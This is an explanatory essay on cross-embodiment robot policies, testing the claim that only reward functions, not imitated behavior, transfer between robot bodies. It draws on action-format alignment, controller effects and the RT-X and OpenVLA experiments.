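# Cross-embodiment robot policies as evidence that copied behavior transfers

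## The claim that only rewards transfer, and the terms needed to test it

A cross-embodiment robot policy is a single neural network that controls several kinds of robot after training on demonstrations from all of them. A robot's embodiment is its physical setup, which includes its arms, joints, gripper, sensors, cameras and controller. Most cross-embodiment policies learn by imitation, in which people steer the robots through tasks and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Their makers report that experience on one body improves performance on another. If that holds up, it bears on an older claim in machine learning that copied behavior stays tied to the body it came from, and that only the goal behind it, written as a reward function, carries over to a new body.

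Suppose operators have steered a two-armed robot, robot A (the source robot), through folding a few thousand shirts. A laundry wants the same skill on robot B (the target robot), which has longer forearms, a different gripper and a camera in another place. The laundry could collect all the demonstrations again on robot B, but that is slow. Lee (2026) reports in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that workers steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months for RT-2, a model Google announced in 2023. So the laundry would rather reuse robot A's recordings. It could reuse the operators' actions, or it could try to infer the operators' goal and have robot B pursue that goal in its own way.

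### Policies, rewards, and two ways to learn from a demonstration

A policy is a rule that maps a robot's observations and instructions to an action. RT-2, for example, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a policy built on a network that had already learned from images and text. According to Lee, the model received a camera image and an instruction, then returned a short string of numbers that specified the gripper's target position, angle, and opening width. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times for one task.

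Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's observation. The usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,c,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, c)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ the observation, $c$ the context (an instruction, for instance), $a$ the action the operator took and $\theta$ the network's weights. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to what the operator actually did. If the network outputs one continuous command with Gaussian noise of fixed width, minimizing this loss amounts to minimizing the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated command. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write the same objective for a run of future actions at once, since many current policies predict in chunks. Notice that the formula contains no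 term for whether the shirt ended up folded.

Cloning has a well-known weakness even on the original robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the training data cover only the situations the demonstrator visited, so a small error such as a misaligned grasp can put the robot in a situation the data don't cover. On robot B, even the first camera image would be outside the training data.

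A reward function is a rule that scores situations or actions by how well they serve the task. For shirts it might be minus the area of cloth that sticks out of a target rectangle. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that makes the expected total score as large as possible,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

with $s_t$ the state of the world at step $t$ and $\gamma$ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. A reward function moves no motors by itself. Somebody still has to run a planner or a good deal of trial and error on robot B to turn the score into motion.

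Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for behavior that is optimal. They called its central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behavior. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, gives the trivial example of a reward of zero everywhere, which always fits because it makes every policy optimal.

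For a world with finitely many states, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit. Label the expert's choice in each state $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. A reward vector $R$ explains the expert's behavior if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 .$$

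The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the long-run value of each state when the expert keeps following the same policy, so the condition requires that no other action lead, on average, to better states. Among the rewards that meet this condition, Ng and Russell preferred one that makes the expert's action much better than the next-best action, and they penalized large rewards to keep the answer simple.

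### Where the claim comes from

The reward-transfer claim goes back to the same 2000 paper. In a sentence that The Gradient quotes, Ng and Russell held that the reward function, and not the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) repeated the claim and called it a presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. They offered it as a reason to look for the reward, and their experiments did not establish it.

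The usual argument for this claim is that the best policy depends on both the task and the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to each action. If the dynamics change, the best policy changes, even if the task stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) argues in similar terms that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained in, while a reward can in principle carry over.

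Some arithmetic makes this vivid. Suppose robot A's arm is 40 centimeters long, and at some point in the fold its cloned policy turns the shoulder by 10 degrees. The hand sweeps about 7 centimeters. The same command on a 60-centimeter arm sweeps the hand about 10.5 centimeters, and the sleeve lands in the wrong place. The score for cloth outside the rectangle needs no correction at all, because it never mentioned an arm. (The example also hints at a way out, since a command of the form "move the hand 7 centimeters left" would have survived the change much better.)

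This is a good argument about the true reward, but a robot that learns from demonstrations has only an inferred one. The transition matrices in Ng and Russell's condition describe how robot A moves, so which rewards count as explanations depends partly on robot A's body. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, agree that moving an expert's policy to a new setting can fail. They add that rewards which explain one behavior equally well can lead to different behaviors when the setting changes. Choosing among those rewards requires something beyond the demonstrations.

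*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows how a learned reward can depend on the dynamics of the robot it was learned on. If $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ leaves the best policy unchanged. Watching an optimal expert therefore can't reveal whether the reward includes this term. If the learned reward takes only the state and the action as inputs, the term has to use a prediction of where the action leads on robot A, and that prediction is wrong on robot B. In the extreme case, the learned reward is highest for whatever action the expert would have taken, so maximizing it reproduces the cloned policy.

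The formal work also covers a narrower kind of change than the laundry example does. Villin and colleagues, and Lazzati and Metelli, keep the sets of states and actions fixed and vary how actions lead from state to state. Replacing a six-joint arm with a seven-joint arm changes the set of actions. A reward that takes joint commands as input is then undefined on the new robot until someone translates it, while a reward based on the shirt's position still makes sense. So the claim that rewards transfer is plausible for rewards about the object, but much less plausible for rewards about the arm.

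### Three strengths of the claim

People who repeat the claim do not all mean the same thing by it, and evidence that sinks one version can leave another untouched.

The strongest version of the claim is that only rewards transfer. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes close to this, stating that an imitated policy is unusable after a significant shift of domain, while a learned reward can still train a new policy. The claim would be refuted by one policy trained purely by cloning that does better on robot B because its training data included robot A's. Showing this requires a comparison with the same network trained without robot A's data, and no reward can be used in the training. A defender could still argue that the two robots were too alike for the shift to count as "significant", so whoever runs the test should say beforehand how different the bodies need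 to be.

A more moderate version says that rewards transfer further than copied behavior, which may still survive some change of body. Fu and colleagues take this view when they call the expert's policy a "less portable representation for transfer". A test would give both methods the same demonstrations from robot A. One method clones them, while the other infers a reward and optimizes it on the new robot. The experimenter then repeats the comparison on robots less and less like robot A. The claim fails if the cloned policy still works on robots as different from robot A as the reward does. Such comparisons are rare. In one set of small simulations, which changed the dynamics but involved no robots, Villin and colleagues found that cloning did slightly better when both methods had learned from a single setting. Even an impressive cross-embodiment policy that runs on many robots is not evidence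 for or against this version if the experiment didn't include a reward-based method.

The remaining version of the claim is that transferring rewards takes fewer resources. Testing it means counting the operator hours, robot hours, computing and dropped shirts it takes for robot B to reach a fixed success rate. A pooled policy that reached the same rate with less would count against the claim. There is some reason to expect that outcome. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that inverse reinforcement learning had generally been less efficient than direct imitation and had not been shown to work on tasks as complex. Villin and colleagues note that learning a reward from several settings requires computing a new optimal policy for each one. On the other hand, imitation uses a great many demonstrations, each of which takes a skilled operator's time. The comparison also depends on how the work of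 collecting the original data is divided. Recording a hundred thousand tasks is a lot of work for one new robot, but much less per robot if the data serve fifty.

The versions of the claim differ in more than strength. If only rewards transfer, they must transfer further than cloned policies. But a reward might transfer to bodies that no cloned policy can, and still take more resources to use on every body where both work.

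### A policy cloned from one robot, and a policy trained on many

Abbeel and Ng had a simple kind of imitation in mind. They described most earlier methods as supervised learning of a direct mapping from states to actions. In their experiments on a 128 by 128 grid, one baseline took the expert's action in any state where it had a record of one and chose at random everywhere else. Such a rule predictably transfers badly, because it can't apply what it copied even to an adjacent square where no expert action was recorded.

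We can write such a policy as $\pi(a \mid o)$. Its data come from one body, so they don't separate what the task requires from what that body requires. If robot A always approaches the collar from the left, the reason might be the shirt or an awkward elbow, and we can't tell which from the recordings.

A cross-embodiment policy has a different form, $\pi(a \mid o, \ell, e)$, where $\ell$ is the instruction and $e$ identifies or describes the embodiment. Mehta and colleagues allow for exactly this, listing an embodiment descriptor among the things a policy's context can include. In practice $e$ need not be a separate input, since the arm is often visible in the camera image. Training minimizes the cloning loss summed over robots:

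$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{e} w_e\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D_e}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell, e)\right]$$

Here $D_e$ is the set of demonstrations from robot $e$, and $w_e$ is their weight. Large shared collections such as Open X-Embodiment supply these demonstrations.

The argument that a policy mixes the task with one body's dynamics is much weaker for this second kind of policy, because the data show the same task on several bodies. In principle, the network can learn which parts of the behavior change with $e$ and which do not, but the loss does not require it to. A large enough network could fit each robot's data with a separate rule, share nothing between robots, and score just as well on the training data. It would then be a set of single-robot clones, and the old argument would apply to each one. Experiments can test whether training produces sharing by checking whether one robot's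 data change the policy's behavior on another.

The network learns from pairs of situations and actions, each labeled with an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and never receives a score for how the shirt turned out. Someone who holds that only rewards transfer could object that the instruction names the goal, so perhaps it serves as a reward and the policy is not purely copied behavior. The objection has some merit, and Mehta and colleagues list a reward specification as another possible form of context, but an instruction does not score the result.

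Pooling data across bodies can also help methods that infer rewards. Villin and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that expert demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can remove the ambiguity about the reward. A fair comparison would therefore give both methods data from many bodies. Comparing a policy trained on many robots with a reward inferred from one would mostly measure the benefit of varied data.

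### Four grades of transfer

"Transfer" covers results of very different difficulty. Positive transfer means better results on the target robot than training without the other robots' data gives, and negative transfer means worse. Beyond that, it matters what the target robot had already practised. In terms of the laundry:

1. Other robots' data improve a known robot on its known tasks. Robot B already has shirt demonstrations of its own, and adding robot A's raises its success rate.
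2. A known robot does a task seen only on other bodies. The training data show robot B stacking cups and opening drawers but never folding a shirt, and it folds one. This is zero-shot for the task on that robot, though not for the robot.
3. A new robot succeeds after a little data. Robot B was absent from the original training, and a short round of further training on its own demonstrations is enough. This is few-shot for the robot.
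4. A new robot succeeds with none. The policy has never trained on robot B's data and controls it anyway, which is zero-shot for the robot.

Each grade needs its own comparison. For grade 1, it is the same network trained on robot B's data alone, and even a clear gain over that network could have a mundane explanation, such as better recognition of cloth. For grade 2, the experimenter should remove robot A's shirt data, keep everything else, and check that the skill disappears. For grade 3, the comparison is a policy trained on the same small amount of robot B's data, with no pooled training beforehand. Grade 4 looks the simplest, because a policy with no relevant experience should score close to zero, but the test depends heavily on how new the robot really is.

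For that reason, the grade numbers are only a rough guide to difficulty. A policy that moves without further data to the same arm with a different gripper has reached grade 4, but this may be less informative than a grade 2 result between a single arm and a humanoid. A well-controlled result at any grade is evidence against the claim that only rewards transfer, though grade 1 results are the easiest to explain away. Grades 3 and 4 also specify how much data was needed from the new robot. No grade can show whether rewards transfer further than copied behavior until someone tests a learned reward on the same robots.

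## How data from different robots are put into one action format

The pooled cloning loss adds up prediction errors over many robots, so one network must output actions for all of them. Raw recordings don't allow this because their formats differ. Robot A's log might list six joint angles thirty times a second, while robot B's lists the speed of its gripper five times a second. Researchers must first convert both logs to a common format, and much of what can transfer later depends on how they do it.

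### The Open X-Embodiment dataset

Many cross-embodiment policies draw on one public collection, *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), which pools 60 existing datasets from 34 labs. It contains more than a million trajectories, each a step-by-step recording of one attempt at a task. The data covers 22 embodiments, ranging from single arms to two-armed robots and quadrupeds.

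The team converted every dataset to one storage format, RLDS, which all the major machine-learning frameworks can load. RLDS lets each dataset keep its own cameras and action type. For example, one lab's dataset can contain images from two depth cameras and joint commands, while another's contains images from one color camera and gripper commands. The actions therefore still differ between datasets after the conversion.

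The collection is also lopsided. O'Neill and colleagues used a language model to extract skills and objects from the written instructions, and found that most skills belong to the pick-and-place family, with many rarer ones such as wiping and assembling. The Franka arm appears in the most datasets and the most distinct scenes, while the xArm and the Google Robot supply the most trajectories because of a few large datasets. *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that these three robots and the Kuka iiwa account for more than 85% of the real trajectories. It adds that most of the component datasets show a single robot in a fixed environment, so a network may tie what it learns to that robot and environment.

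By 2024 the collection had more than 70 datasets and 2 million trajectories, according to *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes an openly released policy trained on part of it. Ji and colleagues count 2.4 million trajectories in version 1.1, but only about 1.4 million of them show real robots handling objects. The rest include simulation, navigation, walking and human data.

### From a recording to a row of tokens

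The RT-X models are Google's RT-1 and RT-2 networks, retrained on the part of this collection that existed at the time, which covered nine kinds of arm. O'Neill and colleagues describe the common format they used as coarsely aligned.

They first picked one camera view from each dataset and resized the images to a common resolution. They did not correct for camera position, so the same cup could appear at the top of one robot's image and at the left edge of another's.

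The *Open X-Embodiment* team then converted each recorded action into seven numbers for the gripper: its position (x, y, z), its orientation (roll, pitch, yaw) and its opening, or the rates at which these change. This kind of action, called an end-effector action, specifies how the gripper or hand should move and leaves the joint motions to a controller, the software that turns a command into motor effort. Some robots, such as an arm that only slides things across a table, never use all seven numbers, so the team set the unused entries to zero, according to the project page.

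The last two steps turn the seven numbers into tokens, the discrete symbols that these networks predict. O'Neill and colleagues normalized each dataset's actions separately, then cut each dimension into 256 equal bins. (An eighth dimension signals the end of the task.) If the normalization simply rescales the range from $a^{\min}_d$ to $a^{\max}_d$ found in dataset $d$, the two steps together assign an action $a$ to bin

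$$k=\left\lfloor 256\,\frac{a-a^{\min}_d}{a^{\max}_d-a^{\min}_d}\right\rfloor ,$$

and when the robot runs, the software reverses the calculation, using the middle of the bin:

$$\hat a = a^{\min}_d+\frac{k+\tfrac12}{256}\left(a^{\max}_d-a^{\min}_d\right).$$

Suppose robot A's x-commands range from −5 to +5 cm per step and robot B's from −1 to +1 cm. If the network outputs token 192, robot A's software decodes it to about 2.5 cm and robot B's to about 0.5 cm. For both robots, the token means roughly "half of the largest forward step in this dataset" rather than a fixed distance.

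Scaling each dataset's actions to their own range lets a slow, delicate arm and a fast, long one both use all 256 bins, and it keeps the network's targets similar in size across datasets. The drawback is that the same physical situation, such as a cup being 5 cm away, calls for different tokens on different robots. A robot with no data of its own also has no range until an engineer chooses one.

A single bad reading can also make the range too wide. If a glitch adds a false 50 cm step to robot B's log, the range grows to 51 cm and each bin to 2 mm. Nearly all of the robot's real movements then fall into about ten bins. To avoid this, *OpenVLA* sets the bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions, rather than between the minimum and maximum as RT-2 did.

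O'Neill and colleagues left two further differences in place. They did not align the coordinate frames, so x may point away from the base on one robot and toward the operator on another. (The project page describes the actions as relative to the gripper frame, which is compatible with this if each lab defined its gripper's axes in its own way.) They also kept each lab's choice of absolute positions, relative positions or velocities. The RT-X robots ran at 3 to 10 steps per second, so a velocity of 5 cm per second moves the hand 1.7 cm per step at the slowest rate and 0.5 cm at the fastest. If 5 cm is an absolute position instead, the hand may have to move backward to reach it. The network has to infer from the image which convention applies.

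More recent projects align much more than this. *PDRVLA* (2026) converts positions to meters and turns all axes so that x points forward, y left and z up, but it leaves each pose relative to the source's base or world frame. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) applies two fixed transformations to every arm dataset, $\widetilde T_d = A_d T_d B_d$, where $T_d$ is the recorded pose of the hand, $A_d$ shifts the robot's workspace onto a standard one, and $B_d$ turns the hand's axes to a standard orientation. *LaST0.5* (2026) discards the recorded action labels and recomputes every action from the recorded motion in one common frame.

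It is unclear how much this alignment helps. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, trained policies with actions written either in a fixed world frame or in the gripper's own frame, with and without pretraining on many robots. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, pretraining lowered average success by less than one point for world-frame actions and raised it by about two and a half points for gripper-frame actions. But the world-frame policies had started higher, and after pretraining the best version of each scored 84.5%. On RoboCasa, a more varied simulated benchmark, the gripper frame did clearly better, scoring 50.0% against 41.7% for the best pretrained world-frame version. On a real arm, with operators who did not know which policy they were testing, results for the two frames did not differ significantly when motion in both was measured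 from the start of a predicted sequence. Wang and colleagues call the gripper frame critical for transfer between embodiments, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

### Joint commands and hand commands

The shirt example hinted that a command to the hand survives a change of arm better than a command to a joint. Two small arms show how the controller makes this possible. Each moves in a plane and has a shoulder joint, an elbow joint and two links. Robot A's links are both 0.4 m long. Robot B has the same 0.4 m upper link and a 0.6 m forearm. With upper link $l_1$, forearm $l_2$, shoulder angle $q_1$ and elbow angle $q_2$, the hand is at

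$$x = l_1\cos q_1 + l_2\cos(q_1+q_2),\qquad y = l_1\sin q_1 + l_2\sin(q_1+q_2).$$

Put both shoulders at 0° and both elbows at 90°. The upper links lie along x and the forearms stand upright, with the hands at (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). In this posture a small change $\Delta q_2$ at the elbow moves the hand along x by

$$\Delta x \approx -\,l_2\,\Delta q_2 .$$

An elbow change of −0.1 radians, just under 6 degrees, therefore moves robot A's hand about 4 cm and robot B's about 6 cm. (Both hands also drop by 2 or 3 mm, which we can ignore.)

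Suppose instead that robot A's policy has learned to output "4 cm along x". Each robot's software then runs the calculation backward, from hand motion to joint motion, a step called inverse kinematics. The result is −0.04/0.4 = −0.1 radians for robot A and −0.04/0.6 ≈ −0.067 radians for robot B. The same command therefore moves both hands 4 cm, even though neither the policy nor its training data contains the length of robot B's forearm.

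Hand commands rely on inverse kinematics, which becomes unstable near postures called singularities, where a tiny hand motion needs a large joint motion. For these two arms, that happens when the elbow is nearly straight. Extending robot A's hand by 1 mm takes about 0.0035 radians of elbow rotation when the elbow is at 90°, and about nine times as much when it is 10° short of straight.

In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in more than 13,000 real-world trials. In their main comparison, each policy controlled one type of robot, and joint commands generally did better. When actions were expressed as changes from the current posture, the stronger of their two network types averaged 88.0 points on their progress scale with joint commands and 82.9 with hand commands. When they trained on two makes of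 arm together, hand commands did better than joint commands in some comparisons. They recommend hand commands for cross-embodiment training because these leave out the details of each robot's joints. The two-arm results are consistent with that recommendation, although two makes of arm are a small sample.

### When a copied policy has the same effect on two bodies

The two-arm example illustrates a general condition. Let $s$ be the state of the scene, including the objects and the position of the hand. For every $s$ that comes up during the task, the controllers of robots A and B must turn the same command into the same hand motion. The objects must respond to that motion in the same way, whichever robot makes it. The policy must also give the same command for robot A's camera image of $s$ as for robot B's.

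If both robots start from the same scene, the policy issues the same command, the hands make the same motion, and the objects end up in the same places. The next scene is then also the same, and this repeats until the shirt is folded. If the policy is partly random, the two robots produce the same distribution of outcomes. Any reward function that depends only on the objects would give both robots the same score, but nobody had to write one.

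This is consistent with the older argument that a change of dynamics spoils a copied policy. When the condition holds, the dynamics relevant to the policy are the effects of hand commands on objects, and these stay the same because the controller compensates for the differences between the arms.

The same command can move two robots differently, partly because their controllers differ. A typical controller acts like a spring, applying torque in proportion to the gap between the joint's actual and commanded positions. Its stiffness is called the gain. If a load needs 10 newton-meters of extra torque, a joint with a gain of 100 newton-meters per radian settles 0.1 radians short of its target, and a joint with a gain of 400 settles 0.025 radians short. At the end of a 0.6 m forearm, those errors are 6 cm and 1.5 cm. Engineers who pool old data usually can't correct for this, because large robot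 datasets rarely report their gains, as Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) found in *Tune to Learn*.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, tested how much damage this does. They fine-tuned one pretrained policy in two ways. One version copied the commands in the recordings. The other learned to predict the hand's actual displacement from each moment to the next, and a small "adapter" then worked out which command would produce that displacement on the robot in use. The adapter is a linear formula,

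$$\hat u = W\,\Delta p + b,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the wanted displacement and $\hat u$ the command. The researchers fitted it to about a minute of random arm movements, and it kept correcting itself while the robot worked. The table gives the success rates that Lee and colleagues report.

| Change between training and test | Copied commands | Displacements with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None (lifting a box onto a desk) | 98% | 96% |
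| Another Franka arm of the same model | 18% | 84% |
| Half the controller gain | 25% | 95% |
| One and a half times the gain | 0% | 100% |
| Box of 530 g instead of 90 g | 0% | 92% |
| Policy trained on UR5 data, run on a Franka (sweeping a cloth) | 0% | 92% |

The second row is surprising because both arms were Franka Research 3 robots with the same controller software, one built in 2022 and the other in 2024. When the researchers replayed a single recording, the hand strayed by 6.3 mm on the arm that had made it and by 32.6 mm on the other. Replaying the UR5's cloth-sweeping commands on the Franka caused a far larger error, averaging 17 cm, which the adapter reduced to 2 cm.

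Differences in control rate break the condition in a similar way. A hand moving at 15 cm per second covers 5 cm per step at 3 steps per second, but 1.5 cm per step at 10. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) treats this as a data-cleaning problem, since robots in different datasets move at comparable speeds but are recorded at different frame rates. Control rate also matters at run time. When Lee and colleagues doubled it from 15 to 30 commands per second, the copied-command policy's success rate fell by 48 points because the arm no longer had time to finish each motion. The adapted policy kept its success rate and finished in 8.1 seconds instead of 12.4.

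Reach is a harder limit because no controller can overcome it. Robot A's hand can reach up to 0.8 m from its shoulder. Robot B's can reach 1 m, but its unequal links keep the hand at least 0.2 m from the shoulder. When Ji and colleagues replayed recordings from 16 datasets on simulated versions of other arms, most trajectories in two of the datasets went beyond the small WidowX arm's reach, and they left that arm out. Elsewhere the replays were accurate to a few millimeters, but only after a program had searched for a good position for each robot's base. That search doesn't help when an arm is already bolted in place. A reachable path can also be unsafe, since a longer forearm changes where the elbow goes and may push it against a shelf. *EmbodiSteer* (2026) adjusts the joints during execution to keep the arm clear of obstacles while largely preserving the hand's motion.

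Robots that make the same motion can apply different forces. Suppose a policy has two robots wipe a table by commanding each hand to a point 1 cm below the surface. The table stops both hands at the same height, but a controller that behaves like a spring of 200 newtons per meter presses with 2 newtons, and one of 1,000 newtons per meter presses with 10. As a result, only one robot may get its table clean. Lee and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that different forces can accompany the same displacement. Training on achieved motion may make wiping worse, because the recorded hand position doesn't show how far below the surface the operator was aiming.

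Differences in gripper shape cause problems even among simple grippers. A half-open command gives a 4 cm gap on one gripper and 2.5 cm on another, and if the fingers are 3 cm longer, the same wrist position drives them into the table. Engineers can correct for both problems, but they can't do much about a gripper that needs a different grasp. Ji and colleagues assume that all their robots have two- or three-jaw grippers that can share one strategy. *One-Policy-Fits-All* (2026) notes that policies built on a shared end-effector format work well for arms with parallel jaws but don't address many-jointed hands. For human recordings, *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) converts the distance between thumb and index fingertip into a gripper opening, which discards what the other three fingers were doing.

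The policy must also interpret the scene the same way on each robot, and camera view affects this. If one robot's camera faces the table from the front and another's from the side, "move toward the cup" looks like a downward motion in one image and a sideways one in the other. *H-VLA* (2026) expresses every action in the camera's frame, so that a leftward command is leftward in the image. This requires knowing exactly where the camera is relative to the robot. In their tests on a real Franka, Ji and colleagues placed the camera roughly where it had been in the WidowX recordings and cropped the images to match. Policies fine-tuned only on those recordings still did poorly, which they blame largely on the Franka's gripper being white while the WidowX's is black.

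### How much of the transfer the controller does

In the two-arm example, the controller does all the adapting. The policy outputs the same "4 cm" for both arms. Robot B differs only in its 0.6 m forearm, and an engineer entered that length into the inverse kinematics.

The cloth experiment supports the same conclusion with real robots. The displacement policy trained on UR5 data scored 0% on the Franka without the adapter and 92% with it. The adapter, which works with the Franka's existing controller, contains 42 fitted numbers for a command with three numbers for position and three for rotation.

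The task needs both the policy and the controller. The policy has learned, by copying, where the hand should go given what the camera shows, and the controller moves the hand there on this particular arm. A controller with no policy behind it would also score 0%, since it contains nothing about cloths. It therefore doesn't follow that the controller did 92% of the work, and any percentage split between the two would mean little.

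A policy observes the result of each action and can correct a motion that falls short. It can apparently learn to work around the controller it trains with, but this doesn't prepare it for a different one. Bronars and colleagues trained policies that behaved stiffly through a soft controller and softly through a stiff one, and concluded that the policy's learned reactions matter more than the controller's gain. But those policies learned by reinforcement learning with the controller they would later use. When Lee and colleagues changed the gain after training, the copied-command policy did not recover.

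Developers also do part of the work before training, when they choose the data. For *OpenVLA*, they kept only datasets with single-arm end-effector control and at least one third-person camera. *Latent Action Diffusion for Cross-Embodiment Manipulation* (2025) observes that much recent work has avoided the gap between action formats by using only data that already share a format. The condition comes closest to holding for robots that pass such a filter.

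In RT-X, each robot's own controller handled the joints, but the coordinate frames, units and step sizes still differed between robots, so the network had to learn each robot's conventions from that robot's data. Human engineering therefore explains less of any transfer in RT-X than in the cloth experiment. If a robot were missing from the training data, the network would not have learned its conventions.

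The objection that the two robots were too alike to test the reward-transfer claim has some force, because a good enough controller hides the change of body from the policy. That is a fair description of the cloth experiment, and it limits what such experiments can show. They are evidence that a copied policy can remain useful when the arm changes, but they offer little evidence about changes that no controller can hide, such as the switch from a two-jaw gripper to a five-fingered hand. The controller doesn't give imitation a special advantage, though, because a planner that pursued the laundry's reward on robot B would also need the forearm length and much the same controller before it could move a sleeve.

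## What the RT-X experiments found

In October 2023, O'Neill and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and academic labs around the world, published the founding experiment of this field. They retrained two Google networks on recordings from several kinds of arm, then tested whether each arm did better with these networks than with one trained only on that arm's data. Newer policies had overtaken both networks by the middle of 2024, but people still cite the study as proof that robots can learn from one another.

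Google had tried the idea on a smaller scale a year earlier. *RT-1* (2022) describes adding recordings of Kuka arms picking objects out of bins to the data from Google's own mobile robot. The Google robot's success rate in a bin-picking test rose from 22% to 39%, while its score on ordinary tasks fell from 92% to 90%. The same network trained on the Kuka data alone scored 0% on the Google robot, so the Kuka data helped only when combined with the robot's own data.

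### Two networks and nine arms

RT-1-X has 35 million parameters (adjustable numbers). RT-2-X, a vision-language-action model pretrained on web images and text, has versions with 5 billion and 55 billion parameters. Both retrained networks learned robot control by imitation, without a reward function.

The RT-X experiments trained models on data from nine kinds of robot arm. The figure of 22 often cited for RT-X is the number of embodiments in the whole Open X-Embodiment collection. *VLATest* (2024), a study of how to test such policies, mistakenly lists RT-1-X as trained on data from 22 robots. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract by O'Neill and colleagues introduces the 22-robot dataset and then a model trained on "this data". In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) put the RT-1-X training set at 350,000 recordings from 11 datasets.

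The team ran 3,600 trials on six robots and compared the new networks with two baselines. The first, called the "Original Method", was whatever model a dataset's creators had developed for it. The second was RT-1 trained on that dataset alone. Because RT-1 and RT-1-X share an architecture, the second baseline provides the comparison needed for grade 1.

### Gains on small datasets and losses on large ones

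Five of the test datasets were small and covered kitchen manipulation, cable routing, door opening, tabletop tasks on a UR5 arm, and free play with objects. RT-1-X beat the original lab's method on four of the five. *Scaling up learning across many different robot types* (Vuong and Sanketi, 2023) reports mean success rates of 63% for RT-1-X and 41% for the labs' methods. The often-quoted 50% improvement comes from these figures and is relative. The absolute gain was 22 percentage points.

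The labs' methods are an unreliable baseline because different groups built them at different times and with different amounts of tuning. A good Google architecture might have beaten some of them without any other robot's data. O'Neill and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a dataset's creators have presumably optimized their model for it. The second baseline, RT-1 trained on each small dataset alone, is more convincing. RT-1-X had about the same average lead over it, and the architecture can't explain that lead because both models use the same one.

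The average also hides the one dataset on which RT-1-X did worse than the lab's method, a risk *Physical AI* warns about in its advice on testing. The four gains might have come from almost any extra footage of grippers closing on things, because a small dataset usually shows a network only a few objects on one or two tables. The result is positive transfer at grade 1, which allows for this and other mundane explanations.

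The two large datasets came from the Google robot and the WidowX, a small arm whose recordings make up the Bridge dataset. On the Google robot's usual tasks, RT-1, trained only on that robot's data, succeeded 92% of the time. RT-1-X, which has the same architecture but was also trained on the other robots' data, succeeded 73% of the time, a negative transfer of 19 points. RT-1-X did not beat RT-1 on the WidowX either.

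The 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X scored 91% on the Google robot, just below a baseline's 92%, although O'Neill and colleagues write that it outperformed both baselines on the large datasets. At most, this result shows that a big enough network can be trained on eight other arms' data without getting worse at its usual tasks.

Even where RT-2-X did beat RT-1, on the WidowX, we can't tell why. RT-2-X had more robot data, but it was also more than a thousand times larger and had learned from the web. The experiments had no baseline that trained a large pretrained network on robot data from Bridge alone.

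*OpenVLA* later ran that comparison with its 7-billion-parameter policy. It trained one copy on its full mixture of datasets and another on Bridge only, then tested both on eight WidowX tasks with ten trials each. The copy trained on the full mixture scored about 76%, and the Bridge-only copy scored about 46%.

Results on individual tasks suggest where some of the difference came from. Every Bridge demonstration at the sink used for testing starts with the gripper directly above the object. When the test also began that way, the Bridge-only copy put the eggplant in the pot in 8 of 10 trials, and the full copy did so in all 10. When the gripper had to move sideways first, the Bridge-only copy succeeded in only 2 trials, while the full copy again succeeded in all 10. The extra data seem to have helped with reaching, although ten trials per task is few. The developers credit the variety of scenes,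 objects and tasks in the mixture, and such variety does not require a different robot.

### Why the small network fell behind

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the cases where RT-1-X performed worse to underfitting. A network underfits when it can't reproduce even its training data well, usually because it has too few parameters to represent the variety in the data. Pooling datasets makes this more likely because the network must learn the units and step sizes of each one. A network too small to learn them all would learn a compromise that doesn't work well for any arm. When a dataset is small, the benefit of extra data can outweigh this problem. When it is large, RT-1 already gets most of what it needs from that dataset, so the extra data does little to offset the underfitting.

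This explanation is plausible, but the team inferred it from the success rates. A more direct sign of underfitting is low accuracy when a network predicts the demonstrated actions in its own training data. *OpenVLA* reports that the share of correctly predicted action tokens for DROID, a large and varied dataset, stayed low throughout training. Its developers dropped DROID for the final third of the run and suggested that a larger model, or a larger share of DROID in the mixture, might be needed.

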